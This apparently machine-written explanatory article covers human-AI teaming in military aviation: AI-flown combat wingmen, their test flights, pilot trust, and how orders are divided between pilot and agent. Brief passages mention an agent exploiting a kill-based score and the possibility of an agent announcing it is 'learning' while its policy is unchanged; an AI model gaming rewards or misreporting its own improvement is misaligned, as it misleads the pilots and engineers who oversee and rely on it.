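# Human-AI teaming in military aviation: how pilots teach, correct and come to trust AI wingmen

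## What AI wingmen are and how far they have come

In human-AI teaming in military aviation, crewed aircraft and aircraft flown by AI software operate as members of one formation. In its best-known form, a fighter pilot assigns tasks to uncrewed jets that act as wingmen, and the software determines how to carry them out. The United States ordered its first such jets into production in June 2026. Australia, Turkey and Britain have their own programmes.

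### Flight leads, wingmen and collaborative combat aircraft

Fighters rarely fight alone. The smallest working unit is a pair, with a flight lead who commands and a wingman who supports and follows. The lead plans the sortie, briefs it, and decides when to attack and when to leave. The wingman holds position, searches the part of the sky the lead is not watching, attacks the targets the lead assigns, and speaks up when something is wrong. Because both pilots have trained to the same standards and heard the same briefing, a few words on the radio are enough to start a long, familiar routine. After landing they review the flight together, and over many flights the lead learns what this wingman does well and badly. Designers of an AI wingman have to reproduce these duties, this shared understanding and this familiarity, or find substitutes for them.

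A collaborative combat aircraft (CCA) is an uncrewed combat aircraft built to fly with crewed fighters under a pilot's direction. According to Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Air Force Selects Both General Atomics and Anduril for CCA Production*, the US Air Force wants CCA to carry out strikes, reconnaissance and jamming with minimal direction from the pilots they accompany. Much of the appeal is price. The service aims to pay about a third of what an F-35 fighter costs, or roughly $30 million per aircraft. A programme official said it was meeting or beating that goal, though the actual figure is secret. Because a CCA is cheaper and has no crew, a commander can send it into places too dangerous for a crewed aircraft.

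The usual argument against flying an AI wingman by remote control is that air combat moves so fast that even a brief break in the data link could lose the mission, so the aircraft has to make some decisions on board. Caitlin Lee, Jesse Breau and Keeley Erhardt, a defence analyst, an F-16 pilot and a computer scientist, made this argument in Aerospace America around 2023. They also distinguished uncrewed aircraft "tethered" to a human flight lead from swarms sent off on their own. A CCA working as a wingman is tethered in this sense.

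### The aircraft, the flight-control software and the agent

An AI wingman consists of an aircraft, flight-control software and an AI agent. The aircraft includes the airframe, engine, sensors and weapons. The flight-control software keeps it stable and turns commands such as "bank left and climb" into movements of the control surfaces. The agent is the software that decides what the aircraft should do, such as which way to turn, whom to follow and how to cover an area. The US Air Force calls the agent layer "mission autonomy". Engineers can also add run-time assurance, separate software that monitors the agent and blocks or replaces commands that break a safety limit, such as a minimum height.

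The crash of a General Atomics prototype on 6 April 2026 shows why the distinction matters. The aircraft came down shortly after takeoff and was a total loss, but nobody was hurt. General Atomics' *YFQ-42A Returns to Flight Testing* (2026) attributes the crash to an autopilot that miscalculated the aircraft's weight and centre of gravity. The company's president told Aviation Week, in *General Atomics President Explains Autopilot Fault In YFQ-42 Mishap*, that the autopilot was a new, high-performance design made for this prototype. Flights resumed on 21 May with a software fix. Because the fault lay in flight control, the accident is poor evidence about any agent's tactical judgement. But a pilot who relies on an AI wingman also relies on every layer beneath the agent, including flight control.

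Shield AI (2026), the company behind an agent called Hivemind, distinguishes the layers in a similar way. A traditional autopilot follows a route planned in advance. The company says Hivemind can reroute around obstacles, carry out tactics with other aircraft and respond to unexpected conditions. These are the company's claims about its own product, but they illustrate what an agent is meant to do.

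The Air Force buys the layers separately. It owns a common standard, the Autonomy Government Reference Architecture, which every vendor must follow so that one company's agent can run on another company's aircraft. This has worked in at least one case. Anduril, which makes the other American CCA, described in a February 2026 press release carried by Joint Forces News a flight in which a single aircraft flew under two vendors' mission software. Two jets that look identical may therefore behave differently, and what a pilot has learned about one agent may not apply to another.

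### How an agent learns

A policy is the learned rule by which an agent picks an action in each situation. The situation might include the agent's own speed and height, the positions of friends and enemies, and the fuel left. The action might be a harder turn or a change of target. In most modern systems the policy is a neural network, a large set of connected, adjustable numbers, and engineers don't write its individual decisions. To find out what it will do in a particular situation, people generally have to test it in that situation, in simulation or in flight. Ordinary programmed behaviour is easier to inspect. Lee, Breau and Erhardt give the example of the US Army's Gray Eagle drone, which takes off and lands by itself without using anything learned.

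An agent in training receives a reward, a number that measures how good an outcome was. In a practice dogfight, designers might add points for getting behind the opponent and subtract a lot for hitting the ground. The number stands in for what the designers want, but it can leave things out. In a simulated contest run by DARPA, the Pentagon's research agency, an agent beat an experienced Air Force pilot every time. According to the Aerospace America article, it won partly by aiming its gun with superhuman accuracy from angles that looked impossible. A score based on kills favours such shots, but it doesn't measure whether a human would want to fly next to the agent.

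Reinforcement learning trains a policy by trial and error. The policy acts, the outcome produces a reward, and the training program adjusts the policy slightly to make whatever led to a good result more likely next time. This cycle repeats an enormous number of times. Early attempts are very poor, so the practice takes place in a simulator, and the agent may pick up habits that work better there than in real flight. Imitation learning, which trains a policy to copy recorded human actions, offers a more sensible starting point but needs good recordings. Learning usually stops before the flight, so an override or a new order in the air is an immediate correction, which changes what the agent does now but not what it has learned. A lasting correction requires changing the agent's software, limits or training.

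It is unclear how much of the software on today's CCA was made this way. The Air Force and Shield AI announcements describe what the agents do but not how engineers made them. According to Lee, Breau and Erhardt, the Air Force's approach around 2023 was to start with programmed behaviours and add AI gradually, so an agent may well combine the two.

### Four jobs for a pilot

"The pilot's role" in working with these agents can mean any of four jobs. One is the safety pilot, who sits aboard an aircraft that an agent is flying and can take over at any moment, as pilots do on the X-62A, a modified F-16 that serves as a flying laboratory. A CCA has no cockpit for a safety pilot, so people on the ground or in other aircraft, together with run-time assurance, have to provide any protection.

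The teacher works mostly before and after the flight, supplying examples to copy, judging manoeuvres, and telling engineers what the reward leaves out. During the flight, the flight lead gives the agent directives, which are high-level orders such as a task or an area to cover, and the agent turns them into manoeuvres. NAVAIR (2026), the US Navy's aviation command, described a small example in which a virtual F/A-18 fighter acted as mission lead for real BQM-177A target drones. The lead ordered the drones to defend certain patrol areas. When simulated enemy aircraft tried to enter, the drones responded under their own control, beyond the sight of the remote operator.

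The evaluator decides whether an agent is good enough, and for which tasks. This includes deciding how much authority it should have, meaning which decisions it may take without asking a human. The evaluator also watches the pilots, whose trust in the agent (what they believe about it) can differ from their reliance (what they actually leave to it). The aim is calibrated trust, which is high where the agent is reliable and low where it is not. *Air Force advances future of air superiority with CCA contracts* says that operator feedback and combat performance will also help determine what the U.S. Air Force pays for mission software, and that a vendor collects the full licence fee only if the product meets pilots' needs. One person may hold several of these jobs in the same month, and a pilot who helped teach an agent is probably not the most impartial person to evaluate it.

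### What has flown

Nearly all public information about CCA tests comes from the Air Force or from companies competing for its contracts. They announce firsts but do not usually publish how often an agent misread an order or a human had to step in. The events below took place, but the announcements are weak evidence of how reliable the agents are.

Two designs are flying, Anduril's FQ-44A Fury and General Atomics' FQ-42A Vengeance; a Y in front of either name marks a prototype. In September 2026 both were flying alongside crewed fighters, but teaming trials were still to come. *Anduril's YFQ-44A Fury CCA Has Flown Alongside F-35s* (Newdick, 2026) reported that the company was still working toward a true teaming demonstration, and *General Atomics FQ-42A Vengeance CCA Now Flying Together With USAF Fighters* (Trevithick, 2026) reported the same of the Vengeance. Flying beside a fighter is a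 step forward for safety and procedure, but it need not involve any exchange between pilot and agent. Such an exchange came in early October, when an F-22 pilot took control of a YFQ-44A in flight, as reported in *F-22 Controls Collaborative Combat Aircraft In Flight For The First Time* (D'Urso, 2026).

Both types have also fired a missile. On 15 July, the Air Force announced the first shot, in which a YFQ-44A launched an AIM-120, a radar-guided air-to-air missile, over the Mojave Desert. The YFQ-42A followed in November. Rogoway (2026), in *YFQ-42A Vengeance Fires Its First Missile*, emphasized that its missile came from an internal bay, which helps keep the aircraft's radar signature small. Both targets were digital, with nothing in the air to hit (DefenseScoop, *Air Force touts successful CCA live-fire test with General Atomics*, 2026).

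The shots mainly tested the chain from a human order to a weapon leaving the aircraft. The U.S. Air Force, in *Air Force conducts live-fire test for Collaborative Combat Aircraft program*, said it first flew the aircraft with inert missiles to check handling, then checked that it carried out operator commands precisely, and then fired the live round. An Anduril executive quoted by TWZ said that the company's software took in a target track and an operator then tasked the aircraft. The Air Force stressed that humans kept oversight of weapon release. These tests were necessary, but they give little evidence on whether an agent can choose a target well, because on Anduril's account a person gave the order.

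The flight most relevant to agents took place on 26 October, when Shield AI says Hivemind flew several Air Force CCA in formation (Comoglio, 2026, *Shield AI Hivemind Flies Multiple Air Force CCAs In Formation*). Stassis (2026), in *First-ever Collaborative Combat Aircraft fly in formation, demonstrate air combat maneuvers*, called it the first "multi-ship" CCA formation under Hivemind and reported that the aircraft also carried out counter-air tactics beyond visual range, where opponents are too far apart to see each other. If agents can coordinate among themselves, the flight lead can give one order to a group instead of one to each aircraft. A single flight described by Hivemind's maker cannot show how dependable that coordination is.

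Other countries reached some of these milestones sooner. Rogoway notes that Turkey and Australia fired missiles from comparable aircraft before General Atomics did, and that Turkey's Kızılelma shot down an actual aerial target. Australia's aircraft is the MQ-28 Ghost Bat, which Boeing initially developed for the Australian air force. D'Urso (2026), in *F-15EX Eagle II and MQ-28 Ghost Bat Fly Together During Valiant Shield*, reported that it flew with an American F-15EX fighter at the exercise in the Pacific. Britain has unveiled a wingman programme named Storm Fighter, and in Sweden an agent has flown a crewed Gripen E fighter. China displayed several similar uncrewed jets at a parade in September 2025, but observers can't learn anything about the agents from a parade, and few details of Chinese flight tests are public.

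### What is planned

On 3 December 2026, Trevithick and Altman reported in *USAF 'Fighter Drones' Fly Cross-Country To Their First Large Scale Exercise* that CCA had left Nevada for Emerald Flag, an exercise run from Eglin Air Force Base in Florida. Public flight trackers showed two YFQ-42s and two YFQ-44s making the roughly 1,785-mile trip, one of the few facts in the story that outsiders could check. Emerald Flag focuses on networks and command, and it will be the first time these aircraft join crewed fighters of different generations in a large attacking force.

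Lt. Col. Lyndon Bartlett, director of operations for the unit preparing CCA for service, said in September that the CCA part would be small. He expected it to build "intangibles like trust in the CCA", and considered those lessons as important as technical ones, such as whether the button for designating a target works. As of 5 December the Air Force had published no results, and a spokesperson told DefenseScoop to expect only "limited details" afterwards, so outsiders may never learn how much trust it built.

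On 17 June, without waiting for the exercise, the Air Force awarded Anduril and General Atomics production contracts for the first three batches of CCA. It plans to buy more than 150 by the end of the decade and eventually to field about 1,000. Trevithick and Altman report a goal of at least 500 by 2032. For fiscal 2027, the Pentagon has asked Congress for $996.5 million, plus $150 million for advance procurement.

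The choice of AI agent is less settled than the choice of aircraft. Six companies hold mission-software contracts, and three of them, Anduril, Shield AI and RTX Collins Aerospace, won funding for a first six-month round of competition. A second round will follow, and the U.S. Air Force intends to pick one primary supplier for the first generation of CCA by summer 2027. It can still buy licences from any of the six during the six-year contract. Pilots who get used to one agent in the meantime may have to get used to a different one later.

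## Tool, trainee or teammate: three ways to treat the agent

How a pilot works with an agent depends on how the pilot sees it. A pilot operates a tool, teaches and watches a trainee, and shares goals with a teammate as each adapts to the other. Air forces and researchers use all three models, often without saying which one they mean.

### What each model asks of the pilot

Treating the agent as a tool is the oldest of the three models. *Human–Autonomy Teaming* (Lyons, Sycara and colleagues, 2021) compares a pilot setting an autopilot to someone pressing a floor button in a lift. It suggests that the same pilot would balk at flying a dangerous mission with a drone in place of a trusted wingman. The pilot's life depends on a machine in both cases, but an autopilot does a narrow job that the pilot can easily check, while relying on a wingman means believing that it will help when something goes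 wrong. The pilot's reaction is plausible, but it comes from a thought experiment and was not measured.

Operating a tool well means knowing its controls and staying in charge of it. The computer scientist Ben Shneiderman, the best-known advocate of this model, wants a person to preview what a system is about to do, choose and start the action, and then manage it as it runs. *Designing for Work with Intelligent Entities* (McCarthy, 2024), a review of the rival views, describes this procedure. It fits this year's missile shots from CCA quite well, since a person gave the order to fire, but it fits close manoeuvring badly because there may be no time for a preview. The model also leaves the pilot free not to use the agent, although a flight lead who doesn't use a wingman has one fewer aircraft to fight with. Military Officer Magazine's *Teaming Up With AI* describes a pilot in a DARPA air combat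 experiment who kept turning off an AI assistant before it could help, convinced that it would make mistakes.

Treating the agent as a trainee means teaching it and supervising it closely. Wood (2026), in *AI, Trust, and Teaming*, proposes a version of this model based on working dogs. People who use opaque, autonomous systems in war would be "handlers", who must understand a system's strengths and limits and answer for what happens when they use it. The comparison is useful because nobody expects a dog to think like its handler or to take the blame. Wood treats it as a starting point, to be cut back where machines and animals differ, and expects people eventually to regard such systems as collaborators.

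This model demands the pilot's attention. *Loyal Wingmen, Artificial Intelligence, and Cognitive Enhancement* cites an analyst who doubts that fighter pilots in action have time to manage semi-autonomous helpers. A human flight lead also supervises a junior wingman, but that wingman has had years of training before they fly together in combat. If an agent still needs close watching at that point, the pilot has more work to do along with the extra aircraft.

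If the agent is a teammate, the pilot must adapt too. The pilot has to make intentions clear, accept warnings and requests, and sometimes change a plan because the agent knows something the pilot doesn't. The US military has wanted such teammates for years. In *Trusted Partners*, Konaev, Huang and Chahal (2021) described its aim of using intelligent machines as partners to human operators, but judged the systems of that time "still largely tools and not true teammates".

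A single CCA could call for more than one of these models within one sortie. Its pilot might use its formation-keeping like an autopilot, and a minute later watch its choice of search pattern as closely as an instructor would watch a student's. *Research on interaction and trust theory model for cockpit human-machine fusion intelligence*, a paper on air combat, instead presents the models roughly as stages, starting with machines as "servants" and "assistants" and moving on to machines that share authority with the pilot.

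### What a full teammate would have to do

The most cited requirements for teamwork come from Klein, Woods and colleagues (2004), in *Ten Challenges for Making Automation a "Team Player" in Joint Human-Agent Activity*. They started from people who act together, who share a goal, can predict and redirect one another, and have common ground, meaning shared knowledge and assumptions. According to the paper, a machine must also make its own state and intentions plain and interpret its partner's signals to be a team player. Current agents meet these requirements very unevenly.

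Klein and colleagues call the agreement to pursue a shared goal a Basic Compact. People usually enter it without saying so. It commits them to put the team's aims ahead of their own immediate ones, to repair misunderstandings, and to warn the others before dropping out. In 2004 they saw no automation, existing or expected soon, that could enter fully into such a compact. Agents have improved a lot since then, but they still acquire goals differently from people. Engineers set most of an agent's goals before takeoff, through its reward and its programmed rules, and the flight lead adds directives. Suppose the lead runs short of fuel and has to leave while the agent is defending a patrol area. A good human wingman would see the problem and offer to cover the retreat. The agent will do so if its training or programming provides for it, or if the lead thinks to order it.

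A pilot and an agent can also stop sharing a goal during a flight. The National Academies' *Human-AI Teaming* (2022), a review for the US military, notes that most research on teams and trust assumes a shared goal, and says this assumption needs examining in fast-changing, adversarial settings. Better agents may not solve the problem. In one of the review's examples, an agent draws on more information than the human can see and, for good reasons, does something that looks wrong. The human then distrusts it even though it is performing well.

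Predictability has to be mutual as well. Learned agents do poorly here, and the most capable may do worst. Lyons and colleagues warn that reinforcement learning with neural networks produces behaviour that people find hard to understand or anticipate. Their example is a computer game in which two players, each flying a spaceship, try to destroy a fortress. Agents trained for the game learned to spin as they flew, for no reason anyone could see, but the spinning didn't stop a human partner from shooting the fortress. So a pilot may not need to predict an agent's every movement, but does need to know where it will be, what it will attack and when it will give up.

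People under strain tend to get worse gradually, while automation tends to break down suddenly and often without warning, according to the National Academies' 2014 report *Machine and Network Elements of Team Decision Making*. Newer learned systems are often less brittle than the rule-based ones of that period, but a flight lead who can hear fatigue in a human wingman's voice would still need some substitute for that cue with an agent. Agents have also begun to anticipate people. Lyons and colleagues report an algorithm that infers a person's changing preferences in real time. Many earlier methods, they note, assumed that preferences stay fixed, whereas a pilot's change during combat.

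Directability, the capacity to change what a partner is doing as conditions change, is the requirement that present agents come closest to meeting. Navy target drones have accepted orders to defend patrol areas, and an F-22 pilot has taken control of a CCA in flight. Klein and colleagues add that people can set bounds on an agent's behaviour and change them during a mission without rewriting its code. But the National Academies define directability as mutual, with each partner able to direct the other. A human wingman who shouts "break left", for example, is directing the leader. Public accounts of CCA tests describe people giving orders to aircraft, but not aircraft directing people. Obedience can also conflict with judgement, since a wingman that refuses bad orders won't always obey. Lyons and colleagues cite a survey in which most respondents thought autonomous robots should be able to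 refuse orders that break rules of engagement.

Common ground takes more than a data link that shows everyone the same picture. In an Army exercise that Klein and colleagues watched, a critical event appeared on a large shared display, but the brigade commander couldn't tell whether one of the staff had noticed it and telephoned to find out. CCA software can take in a target track, so pilot and agent can hold the same data, but the pilot must also know that the agent has registered the track and is treating it as the same threat. People use radio phrases such as "roger" to give each other this kind of confirmation.

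Problems on airliners show why communication between pilots and automation should go both ways. Klein and colleagues recall that advanced flight management systems sometimes left pilots wondering what the automation was doing, why, and what it would do next. Automation could also compensate for ice building up on a wing without alerting the crew. They learned of the trouble only when the system neared its limits, and then had to take over late and unprepared. Alarms set at a fixed threshold are the usual remedy, but they tend to go off too early or too late.

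Experiments with a synthetic crew member support the same conclusion. In a simulated drone mission, an agent filled one of three seats and humans filled the other two. Lyons and colleagues report that these teams did as well as all-human novice teams but worse than teams with an expert in the agent's seat, and that their members volunteered less information to one another. The agent was built on an older model of human cognition, so how little it volunteered is weak evidence about current software that can converse fluently. Fluency may even make matters worse in a cockpit, where the hard part is choosing what to tell a busy person and when. *A pilot-wellness-informed ecological framework for human-autonomy teaming in future fighter aviation* suggests that under time pressure a recommendation, a reason, a level of confidence and the next action may be more useful than a full explanation.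 This is a sensible specification, but nobody has publicly shown that a CCA meets it.

Klein and colleagues guessed that agents might one day join teams in the way that "a young child or a novice" can, taking language literally and missing nuance. That description doesn't fit present agents very well, because they are far better than human pilots at some tasks, such as aiming a gun in a simulated dogfight.

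### The dispute over the word "teammate"

Some researchers think calling a machine a teammate is harmful. McCarthy recounts that Victoria Groom and Clifford Nass argued in 2007 that machines could not be teammates because they lacked robust mental models and had little self-awareness. In their view, a teammate had to share mental models and a common goal with the group, put the group's needs above its own, see interdependence as good, know and fill its role, and trust the others and be trusted by them.

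Eleven years earlier, *Can computers be teammates?* (Nass, Fogg and Moon, 1996) had reported a laboratory experiment with 56 people, in which just telling participants that they depended on a computer led them to see themselves as part of a team with it. The two results are compatible, and together they make the best case against the word "teammate", because people will give the credit they'd give a teammate to a machine that can't do a teammate's work.

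Shneiderman objects to the metaphor on grounds of design as well as trust. He thinks it leads engineers to imitate people when they should exploit what computers do differently, and he prefers the term "tele-bots", for devices under human control. In *Hitting the Books*, an excerpt from his book, he lists responsibility among the main differences between people and computers, since computers are not legally or morally responsible. SF Magazine's *Robots Aren't Fellow Travelers* cites Lionel Robert of the University of Michigan, who warns that people who treat humanlike robots as peers may misuse them out of emotional attachment, expect them to bear responsibility, and form wrong beliefs about what they are for.

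Evidence for the worry about responsibility comes from much safer work. *To LLM, or Not to LLM (2026)* draws on interviews with designers and developers who use large language models. Some hesitated to use capable systems once these began to contribute to decisions, because they couldn't settle who was accountable. "It's not obvious who owns the outcome anymore," a researcher told the interviewers. The same people found the teammate idea productive for brainstorming, where a bad suggestion does little harm. A bad suggestion can do much more harm when a pilot is sending an armed aircraft towards a target.

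Defenders of the word "teammate", McCarthy among them, reply that critics confuse a machine that is a teammate of humans with one that is as capable as a human teammate. Dogs have hunted, searched for survivors and sniffed out bombs alongside people without resembling them. Defenders also complain that the tool camp argues from easy cases, such as digital cameras and satellite navigation, which never have to decide whether to leave an assigned position because their user is in trouble. Once two parties depend on each other's decisions, someone has to work out the teamwork questions of who leads, what each knows and how each warns the other, even if one party is a machine.

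A third group would drop both labels and measure how well people and machines perform together. McCarthy favours this approach but still finds the teammate metaphor compelling. He cites a study in which human chemists predicted correctly about compounds about 66% of the time, a machine about 72%, and the machine guided by human intuition about 76%, but admits that such measured gains have been rare. Bruni and colleagues, who build these systems, find the tool-or-teammate debate "quite sterile" and propose "sidekick" instead, though a pilot would still have to learn which tasks a sidekick can be left to do.

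The defenders are right about engineering. The 2004 list is still a good way to find out what an agent lacks, and an engineer who thinks only of tools may never ask whether the agent should warn the pilot that it is nearing its limits. The critics have a stronger case about what to tell pilots, because labels alone can change how much people trust an agent. *Low-rank human-like agents are trusted more and blamed less in human-autonomy teaming* reports an experiment in which people trusted humanlike agents more than machinelike ones, and lower-ranked agents more than higher-ranked ones. Neither rank nor a humanlike manner makes an agent fly better. But banning the word "teammate" won't do much, since McCarthy expects users to treat these systems as teammates with little or no prompting.

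The loose usage has also muddled the research. *What Types of Human-AI Teams Exist?* (Hughes and Habli, 2026) sorts 53 experimental papers on "human-AI teams" into five quite different arrangements. In one study, a person and an AI used facial recognition to control entry to a building. In another, two people and an AI flew a reconnaissance mission. A result about trust from the first arrangement may not hold for the second, let alone for a fighter pilot with a CCA, so a general claim about "human-AI teams" is hard to assess without knowing which kind of team was studied.

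### Pilots as parents

Military pilots replaced many of these distinctions with a more everyday one when researchers interviewed them. *The complex relationship of AI ethics and trust in human–AI teaming* (Lopez, Textor and colleagues, 2023) reports on 14 semi-structured interviews with US Air Force pilots about autonomous teammates, trust and ethics. The researchers prepared questions but also followed up on whatever the pilots raised. They then grouped the recurring ideas in the answers, a method called thematic analysis.

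The pilots saw themselves as something like parents to a developing machine. They would feel responsible for its behaviour and might not trust it any less if it acted unethically. But once they judged that it had matured, they would probably lose trust in it after a similar act. To trust it again, they would want to understand how it had reached its decision, though they doubted that they could follow a machine's processing. They would also expect it to indicate that it was improving or planned to improve.

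Lopez and colleagues point out that these answers, oddly, portray the machine at first as an infant that can't bear moral responsibility, and later as an advanced mind that may be too complex to understand. There seems to be no stage in between when people can both hold it responsible and understand it.

Wood borrows a distinction from the psychologists Bertram Malle and Daniel Ullman that helps explain the early forgiveness. They separate performance trust (that the agent is capable and reliable) from moral trust (that it is sincere and ethical). If pilots never gave the young agent moral trust, they could not lose it when the agent acted unethically. They would start to lose it only after they had begun to treat the agent as a moral adult. The interviews did not test this interpretation.

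Fourteen interviews can reveal ideas that a questionnaire would have missed, such as the parental role, which few survey designers would have thought to ask about. But so few interviews can't show how common an idea is. If one pilot in ten would reject the parental role outright, a random sample of 14 would still have about a 23% chance of including no such pilot. The pilots were also predicting how they would feel about teammates they could only imagine. People are often poor at this, and forgiving a hypothetical machine has no consequences. The forgiveness they described was also for unethical acts, so it is weak evidence that they would forgive a wingman for drifting out of formation.

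In a later study, Duan, Weng and colleagues (2024) analysed interviews from an eight-hour experiment in an aircraft simulator and identified the social, emotional and team-related qualities that people wanted in an autonomous teammate before they would trust it. The simulator gave participants more to go on than imagination, but it didn't put their lives at risk. The obvious next step is to put the 2023 questions to pilots who have flown with CCA, and there should be more of them after this month's exercise in Florida.

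Other service members sound less parental. Lushenko (2024), in *Trust but verify*, found that US military personnel generally questioned the merits of teaming with machines in a hypothetical war against a near-peer opponent. Their trust depended on technical specifications, perceived effectiveness and regulatory oversight. A careful buyer would judge equipment in much the same way, which suggests that the tool model persists in the military. The two studies don't contradict each other, because they asked different people different questions, but they are a reason not to treat the parental role as the military's settled view.

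### Where the comparison with a child breaks down

Unlike a child, who grows up whether or not anyone intervenes, an agent whose learning stopped before takeoff changes only when someone changes it. It will have the same policy after 500 sorties as it had on the first, even as the pilots around it gain experience and the recordings accumulate. Some agents do adjust to a particular pilot in flight, within limits set by their designers, but this is designed behavior rather than growing up.

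This makes the pilots' forgiveness riskier than it sounds. A flight lead can forgive a young wingman's mistake partly because the wingman will probably remember it. An agent that misjudges a situation will tend to misjudge it again, and so will every other aircraft running the same version. Patience makes sense if engineers are working on a lasting correction, but otherwise the pilot is just getting used to a fault. Unlike a parent, the pilot can do little about it, because the people who can retrain the agent work for the vendor.

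Updates can weaken the comparison with a human trainee. Retraining may change an agent's existing habits, such as how it holds position in cloud, whereas a human wingman who has learned to do this won't return from leave flying differently. An agent's skills also develop unevenly. It may be superb at intercepting a target but poor at noticing that the target makes no sense, so a pilot who judges that it has "matured" overall could give it a task it does badly.

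The pilots' wish for a sign of improvement needs the same care. Engineers could easily make an agent announce that it is learning from its errors without changing its policy. Reassurance may also not work after an ethical failure. Lyons, Hobbs and colleagues (2023), in *Responsible (use of) AI*, cite an experiment in which neither an apology nor a denial restored people's trust. A pilot would learn more from being told what the engineers changed and how the new version performed in the situation where the old one failed.

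The dog handler's version of the trainee model has the same weakness, since a dog learns from its handler on the job. It is a better model of responsibility than the parent's version, because the handler stays responsible however good the dog becomes, while a parent expects to hand responsibility over one day. The sense of responsibility that the pilots described may also weigh on them. *Conscientious Centaurs*, a theoretical article on moral injury, explores how combatants could come to feel morally responsible for what a machine did by itself.

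An agent can still be treated as a trainee, since people have to teach it and watch it. Squadrons already keep records of what each human wingman is qualified to do, but an agent's record would have to name the software version as well as the task, and the agent would need a new check whenever either changed.

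## Dividing the work between pilot and agent in flight

A flight lead with an AI wingman must fly one aircraft while directing another. How much attention the second aircraft takes depends largely on the kind of order its agent can follow. If the agent understands "search that valley", the pilot can give the order in a few seconds. If it needs every turn spelled out, the pilot is in effect flying both aircraft, with a worse view from the second.

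### Four levels of order

Orders to an uncrewed aircraft fall roughly into four levels.

| Level | Example | What the pilot specifies | What the software decides |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stick and throttle | Bank 30 degrees, add power | Every control movement, continuously | How to keep the aircraft stable |
| Manoeuvre | Turn west and climb to 25,000 feet | Heading, height and speed, or a named manoeuvre | How to get there |
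| Task | Search this area for vehicles | The area, the object, the deadline and the limits | Route, height, speed and use of sensors |
| Intent | Let nothing surprise the strike group from the north | The purpose, the priorities and what is forbidden | Which tasks to do, and when to change them |

With stick-and-throttle control, a human flies the aircraft remotely. This needs an unbroken link with very little delay and the human's full attention, so it suits an operator on the ground better than a fighter pilot. Air Force Times quotes Jason Levin, an engineering executive at Anduril, as saying that "no operator with a stick and throttle" is flying the company's CCA behind the scenes.

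A short delay in manoeuvre orders is acceptable because the aircraft can hold a heading by itself. But the agent has no information about the heading's purpose, so the pilot has to notice if it leads towards a thunderstorm or a missile battery.

A task order gives the agent a goal, so it has some freedom to adapt. It can fly around a storm and come back for the part of the area it missed. But the order can be ambiguous. "Search" could mean one quick pass or a slow look at every building, and two pilots who have trained together already know which is meant. To address this, Christopher Miller and Raja Parasuraman proposed a "playbook" in *Designing for Flexible Interaction Between Humans and Automation* (2007). The human and machine agree beforehand on a set of named plays, and the human then calls one and adds only the details that differ this time.

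An order that states the pilot's intent is the shortest to give but the hardest to get right. An agent ordered to protect a strike group from threats to the north might chase a decoy for 60 miles and leave the group exposed. A good human wingman wouldn't, because they know what the lead cares about. The agent needs limits on how far it may go, how much fuel it must keep and how much risk to itself is acceptable. Somebody has to set these limits before takeoff, so giving higher-level orders moves much of the pilot's work from the flight to the briefing.

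A pilot can also mix levels. In one exercise an F-22 pilot sent orders to an MQ-20 Avenger, a jet that has stood in for a CCA for more than five years. According to GA-ASI, the General Atomics company that builds the MQ-20, the pilot directed it to perform tactical manoeuvres, adjusted its waypoints, and gave it patrol and engagement tasks. If a task order goes wrong, the pilot can switch to a simpler order that leaves less to interpretation. But simpler orders take more attention, and the pilot will need them when attention is scarce.

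Weapons are an exception at every level. The U.S. Air Force says that only a human operator can decide to release a weapon. But Gen. Dale White, who oversees the programme, said after the July missile shot that CCA can carry out the firing sequence "autonomously within pilot-defined parameters". The two statements are compatible if a person sets the parameters and gives the order, and the software then carries out the sequence. Neither specifies how long before launch the person must decide, which matters because a pilot who consents two minutes before launch knows less about the target than one who consents at launch.

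### The F-22 and the YFQ-44A

In early October 2026, an F-22 pilot directed a YFQ-44A drone in flight over California, controlling it only at the level of tasks. The Air Force announcement, as quoted by D'Urso, describes the pilot as an airborne "quarterback" who was "issuing high-level tactical directives". *Wystarczyło wydać rozkaz. Pilot myśliwca zrobił coś wyjątkowego z wojskowym dronem* (Łysoń, 2026), a Polish account of the test, adds that the pilot updated the drone's tasks during the flight. The drone's onboard software interpreted each order and worked out the path, speed, height and manoeuvres.

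The aircraft carried out what the Air Force called dynamic flight manoeuvres and simulated combat tasks. *US Air Force F-22 pilot controls unmanned FQ-44 in flight* (Stassis, 2026) lists six participating organisations: the 412th Test Wing, the 422nd Test and Evaluation Squadron, the 309th Software Engineering Group, the Experimental Operations Unit, the F-22 System Program Office and the CCA Software Autonomy and Teaming Branch. The Air Force plans to use the data for software integration, further testing and new ideas about how to employ CCA.

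The 2026 flight followed a rehearsal on 21 October 2025, when an F-22 pilot flying from Nellis Air Force Base in Nevada directed an MQ-20 that stood in for a CCA. GA-ASI ran the rehearsal with Lockheed Martin, which makes the F-22, and L3Harris, which supplied the radios and data links (GA-ASI, 2025). The 2026 flight used a drone designed from the start as a CCA. According to D'Urso, the F-22 will be the first fighter to work with CCA in service, so this was the pairing the Air Force most needed to try.

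According to Łysoń, the Air Force did not disclose the maximum range of the link, the delay in the system, how often the pilot had to intervene, or how much the pilot's workload grows with each extra aircraft. These are most of the numbers needed to judge the division of work. The phrase "high-level tactical directives" could describe a flight in which the pilot gave five orders and the agent carried them all out sensibly, which would be a strong result for task-level direction. It could also describe one in which the pilot had to repair three of the five, which would be little more than a useful test flight.

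### A battle manager in a trainer

Lockheed Martin and the University of Iowa's Operator Performance Laboratory put a human "battle manager" with a touchscreen aboard an L-39 Albatros, a jet trainer. According to Defense and Munitions, AI agents flew two other jets, both L-29 Delfins, and the manager told them which targets to attack. The pair then cooperated to beat two mock enemies. The sensors and weapons were simulated, but the agents sent their commands directly to the aircraft's autopilots. This was the third test of its kind and the first in which a human in the air oversaw the agents in real time.

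The manager gave about the same level of order as in the F-22 flight, choosing the targets and letting the agents choose how to attack them. But an L-39 has two seats, so the manager need not also fly the aircraft, whereas the pilot of a single-seat F-22 must direct the agents while flying, watching the radar, talking on the radio and surviving. The Iowa tests are therefore better evidence of whether two agents can turn one person's assignments into a coordinated attack than of whether a fighter pilot has time to make the assignments.

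One suggestion is to give the job of directing the agent to someone other than the flight lead. D'Urso reports that the Air Force is considering CCA for the F-15E and F-15EX, which have a second seat. A battle manager could also sit in a larger aircraft farther from the fighting. The manager would have more time and a bigger screen, but would know less about what the flight lead was about to do. Two people would then need to agree before either could direct the agent, and a quick change of plan would have to go through both.

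### One search from order to return

Suppose a flight lead wants to know whether there are vehicles in a 30-by-20-nautical-mile rectangle of desert. Any agent that accepts task orders needs some version of the steps in this hypothetical sortie.

The pilot marks the rectangular search area on a screen and adds what to look for, a 15-minute deadline, a minimum height and a border the aircraft must not cross. The fuel reserve and the rule for a lost link come from the briefing.

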